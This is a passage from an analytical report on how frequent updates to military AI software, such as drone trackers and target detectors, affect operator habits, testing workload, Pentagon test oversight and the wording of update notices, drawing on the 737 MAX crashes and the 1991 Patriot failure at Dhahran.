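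Even a pilot who revises beliefs promptly needs evidence. The new detector in the example is wrong on 7.5% of open-ground images, so a pilot who suspects a pattern only after seeing three errors would need about 40 open-ground cases with known results. An analyst might go through that many in an hour, if someone reported which boxes were wrong. A pilot who flies five open-ground attacks a day and learns the outcome of half of them would need about 16 days. With a new version every two weeks, that pilot would still be learning one version's faults when the next arrived.

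## Whether old habits persist after a system changes

A pilot who knows how a new tracker differs from the old one may still fly as if nothing had changed, because much of what people have practised becomes automatic. Someone who moves to a keyboard with the delete key in a different place will keep hitting the wrong key for a while, even after memorising the new layout. Psychologists call this negative transfer, when a skill learned on one system worsens performance on a changed one.

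### The same cue and a new response

In early experiments on transfer of learning, people learned to answer one word with another. When they then had to learn a different answer to the same word, the old answer interfered. They had much less trouble learning new answers to new words. Similarly, operators think about what to do when a screen is unfamiliar but repeat their old actions when it looks familiar.

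The risk is greatest when the displays and circumstances look alike and the actions are similar but have very different consequences, according to a study by Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens excerpted in PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014), a brief for aircraft operators.

Suppose that pressing a button a second time used to cancel a drone's lock on a target, but after an update the second press confirms the attack. The pilot sees the usual picture, notices a bus, and presses the button again to cancel, which confirms the attack. If the update had moved the cancel function to another button and disabled the old one, the pilot would see that nothing had happened and could look for the right button.

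Experience may not keep operators from carrying old habits over to a changed system. Besnard argues in *Interface changes causing accidents* that expert operators inevitably reuse their old actions on a new device because doing so saves mental effort and usually works well enough.

### What practice and time pressure do

*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practised for about 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the images. The group with more practice pressed the old keys more often when people had little time to respond, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

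Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, ran a similar test with 28 people recruited online. Over six sessions and 1,440 trials, participants learned whether to phone or cycle to each of four coloured buildings. The rule then changed for two buildings, and participants practised the new rule without time pressure until they got more than 80% right, so they knew it when the main test began.

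With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, participants were right 89% of the time on the unchanged buildings and 64% on the changed ones. That 25-point gap shrank to about 8 points when they had more than 1.1 seconds. There were only two possible responses, so every wrong answer on a changed building was also the old answer, and some of these errors may have been guesses rather than habit. But participants were not guessing much, since they got 89% right on the unchanged buildings.

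Rafei and colleagues gave another 29 people the same training and then told them to stop responding to two of the buildings. Even with the least time to respond, they correctly held back in about 83% of cases, and more time did not improve this. Old responses may therefore cause the most trouble when a person has to replace one action with another under time pressure, and less when they only have to hold back.

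Extra practice on an old action can also slow people who choose the correct new one. In an experiment cited in *The evaluation of devaluation*, heavily trained people took longer to do so than lightly trained ones. Stress and distraction probably also make old responses more likely, because they take up attention needed for the slower, deliberate choice, but these experiments varied practice and time, not stress.

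These fractions of a second matter less to a drone pilot than they might seem. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a pilot choosing a truck from a kilometre away has plenty of time to remember the new rule. Only a decision in the last few metres, such as breaking off when a civilian appears, would be as rushed as those in the laboratory.

An outdated mental model, by contrast, can cause harm even when the operator has plenty of time to decide. New recognition weights usually don't change the controls, but they do change when the operator should trust the software, so outdated expectations are probably the bigger risk for most updates. The experiments in which online workers used an updated AI adviser came closer to measuring this risk than the key-pressing experiments did.

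### How the Boeing 737 MAX changed

The best-documented accidents involving old habits and changed software are the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed rules written by engineers and did not learn. Boeing also changed it before the aircraft entered service, and for pilots the change came when they moved from an older 737 to the MAX.

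According to the FAA (2020), Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward, made the control column feel lighter than American rules allow in some manoeuvres near a stall. MCAS restored the expected feel by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to go down. It acted when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel the same to a pilot as its predecessor, so it deliberately kept the cues familiar.

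On 737s before the MAX, pilots could stop the stabilizer from pushing the nose down by pulling the column back far enough. This did not work against MCAS. Satcom Guru (2019), a specialist blog, explains that Boeing had to override this response because MCAS was meant to act when a pilot was already pulling back hard. Weeks after the Lion Air crash, Satcom Guru (2018) called the failure of this response "completely unexpected and confusing".

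Pilots could move the stabilizer with the trim switches on the control wheel, but this countered MCAS only briefly. When a pilot released the switch, MCAS reset, and if the faulty sensor still showed a high angle, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds. On the Lion Air flight this cycle occurred more than 20 times.

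As first designed, MCAS acted only at high speed and in conditions unusual for an airliner, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then let MCAS act at low speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

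Boeing had already built a safer version for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | 737 MAX after the 2020 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One at a time | Two, and MCAS stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Nose-down movements | Once per activation | Repeated after each use of the trim switch | Once for each time the angle rises too high |
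| Effect of pulling back on the column | Switches MCAS off | Does not stop MCAS | Always enough to counter MCAS |

Pulling back on the control column out of habit would have worked in the tanker but not in the MAX, so the MAX could have kept the old response in some form.

### What crews and officials did not know

Boeing had commercial reasons to describe MCAS as a small change. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to qualify on the MAX without simulator training, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. The House committee found minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting in which employees worried that emphasising a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabilizer automatically on older 737s.

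The training authorities lost track of the software as it changed. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the programme's managers approved the stronger MCAS. At 11:16 a.m., Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

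Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's documents listed a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The company never told the FAA or airlines about the slow reaction, because no rule specifically required it to. In June 2016 another test pilot found that MCAS was counteracting their attempts to trim the aircraft. When an engineer asked whether this was a safety problem, a colleague thought it wasn't, although a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

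Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, by name and as a new system. It also said it had told regulators that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators but concluded that the company had played it down. A review by several countries' aviation authorities found that separate groups inside the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so nobody there could easily see the system's full effect. Pilots benefit little from information in a regulator's files if the official who approves their training has not seen it.

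### What the investigations concluded

The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems for the Lion Air crash, and found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. The investigators also noted that a crew unaware of MCAS could mistake it for the Speed Trim System, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. Negative transfer predicts this kind of mistake, since a cue that used to be harmless now called for a quick response.

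The strongest counter-evidence comes from the same aircraft's flight immediately before the crash, when a different crew met the same fault. They followed an existing procedure, using the cut-out switches that disable the stabilizer's motor, and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded at the time that an average crew with no prior knowledge of MCAS could identify the problem and deal with it.

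After a 737 MAX crashed, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 that told crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS by name. Regulators required airlines to give pilots written instructions from Boeing but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The Ethiopian crew crashed four months after the directive.

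Investigators disagreed about why the Ethiopian crew could not recover. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian authority, which gave the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands triggered by false sensor data. The NTSB, the American accident investigation board, called the authority's finding about missing documentation for crews misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months earlier. The board also believed that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft.

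The two positions are compatible. Software that repeatedly pushed the nose down caused the emergency, and a crew that had read the instructions did not carry them out well enough under pressure. The Ethiopian crash is therefore some evidence that a written notice may not be enough when pilots rarely practise the new response.

Neither accident proves that an old habit was decisive. Almost any pilot would pull back when the nose drops, whether or not they had flown an earlier 737, so we can't tell from the crews' actions whether they were following habit or common sense. The faulty sensor also set off other warnings, so the crews had several things to interpret at once. The crashes show more clearly that people can't reliably correct software whose behaviour they don't expect.

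Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew completes a procedure. Boeing revised eight emergency procedures and the training. It also changed the software to fit what pilots were likely to do, limiting MCAS so that a crew can always counter it by pulling back on the column.

### Pilots who fly more than one type

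Airline pilots often fly two variants of an aircraft in the same month. According to *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation*, aviation authorities assume that pilots can switch between slightly different configurations. Pilots who fly two variants usually have to fly each one at least once every three months.

Lyall and Wickens tested a harsher case, in which pilots flew only one type for six months and then had to fly the other without refresher training. They chose procedures where they expected trouble, such as engine failures and missed approaches. They found some negative transfer, and more after the longer delay, but only in a small proportion of the procedures. Their method was sensitive, and they noted that conventional statistical thresholds would have hidden many of these differences.

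In *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, Lyall and New (2005) describe a study of pilots who flew both the Boeing 767-400 and the 777. They first sorted the differences between the aircraft into potentially critical and minor ones, then followed pilots over time to study the critical ones. They traced much of the remaining trouble to one difference in the procedure for an engine failure during take-off, which changed the procedure for a missed approach, and recommended making the two aircraft's procedures the same. This is encouraging for military developers, because a few differences may cause most of the problems.

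The reassuring results come from similar aircraft. Lyall and Wickens attributed the ease of switching partly to the shared manufacturer and many design similarities. *The Common/Same Type Rating* warned earlier that differences beyond certain limits can increase workload and reduce a crew's performance.

Accidents involving less similar aircraft are suggestive but harder to interpret. The captain of the Asiana flight that crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had nearly 10,000 hours of experience, but had spent about a decade on small Airbus jets before he began training on the Boeing 777. Airbus and Boeing automatic throttles, which control speed, work differently. PRISM quotes press reports that investigators were examining whether his training had prepared him for this. Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* gives the example of a Gulfstream crew who flew six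 aircraft with instruments in different places and had an accident while approaching Houston in fog in 2004. Neither accident involved an update or a system that learned.

### Cars and weapons

Carmakers could measure the effect of an update on assisted driving directly, because they can change the software in thousands of cars overnight and compare how the same drivers steer and brake before and after. No published study seems to have used such an update to measure how often drivers fell back on old habits, so there is no effect size for a military developer to use.

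*The cognitive costs of upgrades* reviews studies showing that many users of ordinary software dislike changes to an interface, and attributes this partly to automatic skills and negative transfer. This dislike does not show that users make more errors, but it can lead them to put off upgrades, which leaves them exposed to security risks. A drone crew that remembers a troublesome update might also put off the next one.

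No public accident report on a drone, air-defence battery or command system appears to single out a software update as the reason an operator acted on an old habit. The well-known Patriot missile failure at Dhahran in 1991 came from a timing error in the software, not from the crew's habits. As with faulty updates in general, the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

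### Whether frequent change teaches caution

Advocates of rapid updates could argue that frequent change keeps old habits from persisting. An operator who receives a new version every two weeks may learn to test it before relying on it, while one who has used the same software for three years has no reason to. The key-pressing experiments partly support this, because people with only 40 practice trials fell back on the old keys less than people with 4,000. A pilot who makes five attacks a day would make only 70 with each version, which is much closer to 40 than to 4,000.

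But updates do not reset every habit. If the cancel button has worked the same way through 20 versions, the pilot has about 1,400 attacks' worth of practice with it, no matter how often the recognition model changed. The dangerous release may be the one that changes a long-unchanged feature, and a run of harmless updates would do little to prepare a crew for it.

The experience of mixed-fleet pilots does not answer the question either, because they switch between two stable aircraft and can practise both sets of procedures for years. Drone crews are more like a pilot who has to learn a slightly different aircraft every fortnight, since they get a succession of versions and will never use most of them again.

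One accident suggests that variety can even weaken the sense of what is normal. Before an Emirates Airbus A340 left Melbourne in March 2009, the first officer typed a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes into a laptop instead of 362.9. The software, which was not a learning system, calculated speeds and engine power for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter, and the crew did not notice. The aircraft ran past the end of the runway before becoming airborne, and it hit a light and several antennae.

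Australian investigators, whose report PRISM quotes, found that other crews had also been unable to tell whether such figures were reasonable. Flying several variants seemed to make this harder, because a speed that is right for one may be wrong for another. The investigators thought pilots would need a separate mental model for each variant, and there was no guidance to help pilots build one.

A drone pilot who gets frequent updates could have the same difficulty. The pilot might become more willing to check the tracker but less able to recognise when its behaviour is odd, since any change might be a result of the update. Checking also takes time, which is short in the situations where old responses are most likely to return. After a run of good updates, people may instead come to trust each new version sooner, like the participants who overrated changes to the ball-collecting agent.

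Researchers could test the argument with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could give one group of operators a set of changes all at once and another group the same changes in ten small steps, then reverse one long-standing feature for both and count how often each group used the old response. The result would probably depend on whether the operators had learned from earlier updates that each new version works differently, or only that it works better.

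## Whether testing can keep pace with releases

A pilot who receives a new tracker every two weeks has little time to learn its faults, so testers would ideally find them before release. Testing time depends mostly on how rare a fault they need to rule out.

### How many trials a release needs

Suppose testers fly a new version and count a failure whenever the drone goes for the wrong object. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance drops below 5% at 299 flights, so testers who see no failures in 299 flights can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they need 2,995 flights without a failure. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of flights needed.

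| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed if none fails | Days at 50 a day | Flights needed if one fails | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 | 93 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 6 | 473 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 | 4,742 | 95 |

A two-week release cycle leaves time for six days of flying but not 60. Five crews testing the same version could together fly 250 times a day and finish the 60 days of flying in 12. If each crew tested a different version instead, a tested version could come out every two weeks, but each would be two months old when it reached pilots, and the enemy might have repainted its trucks by then.

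The stricter figure matters because, at a 1% failure rate, a brigade that launches 2,000 drones in a month would send about 20 of them at the wrong object.

Fifty flights a day is plausible for small drones but not for large aircraft. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the 412th Test Wing, which tests aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California, conducts just over 1,900 test missions a year. That is about five a day, so 299 flights would take the whole wing nearly two months.

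Requiring zero failures also means rejecting many good updates. A version with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 flights without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a version with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail the test about one time in four. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need 473 flights.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula treats every flight as independent. If testers attack the same truck 299 times on one clear afternoon, glare that makes the tracker fail on one flight will probably make it fail on many others, and a fault that appears only in fog will never appear. The 299 flights then provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones. To avoid this, testers have to vary the vehicle, background, weather and crew, which can take longer than the flying.

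The test conditions must also resemble those in combat. If 5% of combat attacks take place at tree lines and testers copy that mix, about 15 of their 299 flights will be at tree lines. Fifteen flights without a failure show only that the failure rate there is below about 18%. An enemy who noticed a weakness there would park more trucks under trees. To show a rate below 1% separately for each of ten kinds of scene, testers would need 2,990 flights, which again takes 60 days.

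Some conditions are hard to reproduce in tests. According to Inside Defense, a report from the Pentagon's independent test office found that no national test range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, and that testers had turned to portable kits. Defense Department officials who oversee testing during development call comprehensive testing and fixed configurations "unrealistic" for AI, although they still consider evaluation crucial. Testers therefore have to work out how much they can learn without flying every case.

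### Getting more from fewer flights

Automated regression tests are the easiest way to help testing keep pace with releases. A computer can run a new detector over 10,000 stored images in minutes. If the detector makes no dangerous errors, its rate of dangerous errors on similar images is probably below 0.03%.

Project Maven shows that such tests can stop a bad release. Its team tested every model on data that the supplier had never seen. In 2019 or 2020, a new version of a vision model already in use scored worse than its predecessor, according to the National Academies. Every earlier update had improved the scores, and the model's users needed the new version immediately. The team ran more test data rather than blame the test and release the update. The result was the same, so the team held the update back. It turned out that the supplier had lost several data scientists, and their replacements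 had not tested the model enough.

The Maven team caught a general decline in performance, which is easier to notice than a fault confined to a few scenes. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, so a better detector score is weak evidence that a crew will do better.

Simulators can run thousands of test flights overnight, including flights in weather that the test range does not have that day. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how Army testers build digital models of their vehicle ranges and run far more trials on them than they could on the ground.

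But how far testers can trust simulated flights depends on the live flights used to check the simulator. Suppose testers fly 50 simulated scenarios for real, and the simulator predicted every outcome correctly. It could still be wrong in up to about 6% of scenarios, and some of those errors could be missed failures. A million simulated flights would not remove that doubt, so 50 live checks cannot support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%.

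The Pentagon's office of the director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) rejected only one test plan and one master plan in fiscal year 2025, both because programmes had not set aside enough resources to validate their simulations, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office also warns that rival powers develop weapons faster than the United States develops validated models of them. Recent Navy programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two validated threat models for operational tests. Simulation is therefore likely to be most reliable for things that change slowly, such as how a drone turns in wind, and least reliable for the enemy's latest paint or jammer.

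Testers can save a lot of work by concentrating on cases where two versions disagree. If both versions give the same answer on an image, the update has neither fixed nor caused an error there. Suppose the old and new detectors disagree on 500 of 10,000 unlabelled frames. At a minute a frame, people can check those 500 in a little over eight hours, compared with about 167 hours for the whole set. If the new detector is right on 450 of the 500, the update has removed 450 errors and introduced 50.

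The same idea reduces the number of live flights needed. If the versions disagree in 5% of attacks, the update can add new errors only in that 5%. To show that it adds them in fewer than 1% of all attacks, testers need to show that it fails in fewer than 20% of the cases where the versions disagree. That takes 14 clean flights, all on such cases, instead of 299. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 149 instead of 2,995. At 50 flights a day, 149 flights take three days.

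Those numbers depend on the versions disagreeing in 5% of attacks. If the enemy repaints its trucks and the versions now disagree in 20% of attacks, 14 clean flights show only that new errors occur in fewer than 4% of them. Comparing versions also cannot reveal errors that both make, such as failing to recognise striped trucks. The method is therefore good for finding what an update has changed, but someone still has to measure how well the old version works now.

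Testers can also carry over evidence from earlier versions. If version 7 flew 1,000 times without a failure and testers count each flight as a tenth of a flight for version 8, version 8 starts with credit for 100 clean flights and needs 199 more, which takes four days. The one-tenth weight is a judgement. It is easier to defend if the two versions agree on nearly every stored image, and hard if the new model has a different design. Carrying evidence over repeatedly is risky, because the evidence for version 20 could come mostly from flights by versions it no longer resembles.

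Maven's testers did something similar without a formula, basing the amount of testing on how much had changed. Later versions usually needed less testing than the first few updates. The National Academies' account does not include the number of days saved.

Another approach makes some of the testing unnecessary. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes runtime assurance among its test methods. A simple program monitors the AI while it works and overrides it if it breaks a fixed rule, for instance by steering a drone outside its permitted area. Engineers can test that program thoroughly once and keep it through many updates. The program can enforce the boundary, but it cannot determine whether a vehicle inside it is an ambulance.

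These methods work best together. Testers could run the stored images on the first day, check the disagreements on the second and spend the rest of the week flying where the new version seems weakest. With enough people, this would probably catch most serious faults in a small update within two weeks.

### Fewer people at the Pentagon's test office

The armed services run most American weapon tests themselves, while DOT&E approves the plans for the programmes it oversees and judges the results. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher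 starting figure of 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. On either count, the initial cut removed at least about two-thirds of the office's civilian posts.

Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but the officers who assess individual weapons told its auditors that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps, which matters for testing drones that must work under jamming. Separately, a halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, enough time for four releases on a two-week cycle.

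The office's oversight list also shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had ended or merged. Many of the programmes most likely to update quickly were never on it. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the officers told GAO they feared the services might choose this route to avoid certain tests.

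Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything Congress requires of it, CBS News reported. The office still produced its annual report. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it judged 16 of 26 tests adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, which is similar to the previous nine years. But the cuts came late in that year, and teams had presumably planned most of those tests by then, so the next report will be better evidence of the cuts' effect.

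The reasons these tests were inadequate apply directly to frequent updates. Some tested systems did not represent the ones that troops received, and other systems reached troops before any operational test. DOT&E recommends completing tests with the hardware and software intended for fielding. A programme that releases software every two weeks will struggle to do that if a test takes two months to plan, fly and write up.

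Testing still finds many problems. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness the office could judge that year, it rated only four fully effective. The sample is small and most of the systems were not AI, but the result gives little reason to assume that new versions work.

Some of the delay comes from slow reporting rather than the number of flights. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers traditionally did not share findings until the final report was signed. Developers could therefore wait to hear about a fault that testers already knew about. Sharing results daily would save time without weakening any test. GAO also found that the Pentagon's test policies for its two largest routes for buying weapons mostly did not call for repeated cycles of testing and improvement, though its policies for software called for them more often. In 2023, the National Academies concluded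 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and was not ready to release updates continuously.

In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), Schmidt and Guertin noted that the Navy had shown it could update combat software in the middle of a deployment, but that the Pentagon was losing many of its most experienced testers. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered investment in test facilities and a further reduction in test oversight. Testing could become faster without becoming much weaker if the investment comes first, but if the cuts come first, as they did at DOT&E, updates will get less scrutiny.

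### The labour of keeping one model up to date

A frequently updated model needs other people besides testers. *Planning for AI Sustainment* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2024), by two US Army officers, estimates the other staff needed for a single model that recognises threats in images from a brigade's vehicles. In the example, the brigade takes part in one large training-centre exercise and one or two smaller ones a year.

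| Task | Hours for a smaller exercise | Hours for the training-centre exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model and returning it to use | 32 | 40 |
| Collecting and labelling data | 120 | 320 |
| Monitoring the data | 80 | 160 |
| Monitoring the model | 80 | 160 |

Replacing and certifying the model once a year adds about 180 hours, bringing the total to between 1,000 and 1,500 hours, depending on how many smaller exercises there are and whether they require retraining. That is less than one full-time job. Cruickshank and Kohtz stress that these are illustrative estimates, and that the certification figure in particular could be far off, since nobody had yet done all of that work together for one system.

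A brigade at war might need many more updates. *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2023), by the same officers, argues that a vision model needs retraining whenever the terrain changes or soldiers want to find a new kind of object, which could happen several times in one operation. At 152 hours for each round of retraining and labelling, an update every two weeks would take about 3,950 hours a year, or roughly two full-time people. Putting every version through the 180-hour certification would add 4,680 hours, more than the retraining and labelling themselves, though small updates should need much less certification.

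Money is a smaller obstacle than skill. Cruickshank and Kohtz estimated that using only contractors for nine armoured brigades would cost about $30.2 million over 20 years, and that having soldiers do the routine work would save $11.6 million of that. Soldiers can learn to monitor a model and to retrain it from a written guide, but designing its tests usually takes an experienced data scientist. Better AI tools have probably reduced the hours spent on labelling since 2024, but a brigade that automated its labelling and retraining would send new versions to its few test designers even faster.

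Published figures give only a partial check on these estimates. The Navy's AMMO project, which retrains models for underwater vehicles, reports how long updates take but does not list testing time separately, and the accounts of Maven give neither a regular release interval nor a test time. Without both numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether a programme that updates every few weeks has made testing faster or dropped some of it.

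### Combat use as a test

Advocates of fast updates reply, with good reason, that only combat tests a model against the real enemy. A range cannot reproduce this week's jamming and paint. The number of strikes also supports their case. Ukraine verified an average of more than 2,200 a day in 2025, so even a model used in a tenth of them would pass 299 strikes in a day and a half.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has said that AI models are too complex for dedicated operational tests alone to evaluate adequately. It now plans to collect data from the early use of new systems and build diagnostics into software so that faults are detected sooner.

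But a record of verified strikes leaves out the flights that missed or vanished, so it cannot give a failure rate. The missing results are a bigger problem than the sample size. Suppose a unit flies a new version 1,000 times. Video confirms that 600 drones hit the right object and 20 hit the wrong one, but jamming cuts the picture before the other 380 arrive. The failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Flying 100,000 times would not narrow that range if the unit lost the picture equally often.

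A small number of extra flights can help make up for the missing results, though they cannot replace them. The unit could pick 100 of the 1,000 flights at random before take-off and send a second drone to film how each ends. If none of the 100 hits the wrong object, the failure rate is probably below 3%. The choice has to be random because commanders would otherwise film the most important strikes, which the best crews probably fly, and the sample could then understate the failure rate.

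Engineers can monitor signals such as lost locks or falling scores without labels. These signals can show that something has changed, but not whether the model or the enemy caused it. A model that mistakes vans for army trucks may still keep its lock and give high scores throughout.

Combat data are more informative where people check each detection, as analysts do in Maven. Every box an analyst rejects is a labelled error, and a busy command can collect thousands in a day. But an analyst who accepts nearly every box produces labels that mostly repeat the model's output. The record also omits any vehicle that both the model and the analyst missed. To find these errors, engineers would need a second person to search a random sample of the footage without seeing the boxes.

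The most useful combat test would compare versions. If a brigade assigned the old and new trackers to crews at random, about 400 flights with each would usually be enough to detect a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 60%. A staged release comes close to this, except that developers tend to choose the crews. Detecting a rise in attacks on the wrong object from 0.1% to 0.5% would take nearly 3,000 flights with each version, and the brigade would have to know the result of every flight. It could therefore learn fairly quickly that an update hits more targets, but would take much longer to learn that the update is more dangerous to civilians.

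Testing updates in combat reveals dangers by letting them happen. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that forces which rush AI into use will discover on the battlefield that it does not work as intended. That risk may be acceptable for a tracker that follows a truck the pilot has chosen, because the most likely failure is a lost drone, and the old version loses drones too. But if a drone picks its own targets, a failed trial may kill the passengers on a bus. Testers should rule out the worst errors in such drones before release, even if that leaves them unable to recognise the enemy's new paint for another week.

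## Telling operators what changed and training them again

Crews sometimes have to keep using software in which testers have found a fault, because the corrected version has not reached them or the older version is worse. They then depend on a warning about the fault. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the US Army sent such a warning to users of its Patriot air-defence system. Four days later, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

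### The warning before Dhahran

After the Patriot's radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and looked only in that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction relied on a clock that counted tenths of a second. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the computer lost precision when it converted this count into seconds, because it had only 24 bits for the result. The computer lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted, so the error grew steadily after the computer started.

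| Hours since the computer started | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running for about 20 hours, a Patriot could not track a Scud because its range gate had shifted by 50%. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The fault came to light because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders, fearing that the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit from this with one multiplication, but they did not. They thought the Israeli case was atypical and assumed that other users did not run the system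 for eight hours at a stretch. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

The message of 21 February told users that very long run times could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. It did not define "very long". GAO mentions no instruction to restart the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have been offline for less than five minutes a day. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, and Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

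The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, but the lesson about wording also applies to learned models. Crews needed a condition they could observe, a limit and an action to take, such as restarting after eight hours, but they got a vague condition and a promise of a fix. A drone maker could easily repeat the officials' wrong guess about how crews used the system, since it may know little about how a brigade flies its drones.

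But the Patriot's error depended on a single number, and the same formula held for every battery. A tracker's errors depend on light, background, distance and the shape of the truck, and nobody has a formula that predicts them. A learned model also usually has no fix as easy and complete as a restart.

### What a useful notice contains

The imaginary pilot's new tracker no longer loses trucks at tree lines, but it sometimes jumps from one truck to another there. The release note "improved tracking near trees" would be accurate but would omit the new fault.

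A better notice might read: "You no longer need to wait for open ground. If two vehicles are under the same trees, the box may jump to the other one, as it did on 6 of 40 test flights. Choose a vehicle that is alone. If the box jumps, cancel and select again." The pilot learns which old precaution to drop, which new one to adopt, how common the fault is, what it looks like and what to do. The notice should also list faults that remain, because pilots may otherwise assume the update fixed them.

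Telling operators about new failures matters more than telling them about new features. A pilot who misses the notice for an update that introduces no new errors loses some of the benefit by continuing to take unnecessary precautions. But if the update introduces errors where pilots trust the software, a pilot who misses the notice may hit the wrong vehicle.

Announcing a new model without explaining what changed achieves much less. In their diary study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that a new face-recognition model was available, but gave no details. The users could switch between the old and new models for two weeks. They preferred the new one for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19, and gave conflicting explanations of the difference. One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought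 the old one considered more features of the face. A third suspected the new model of reading text in the photographs. The old model seemed slower to one user because it returned more results, although both models took the same time.

These users could at least compare the models on the same photograph, but a pilot who no longer has the old tracker can compare the new one only with what they remember of the old.

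### When the maker does not know the new errors

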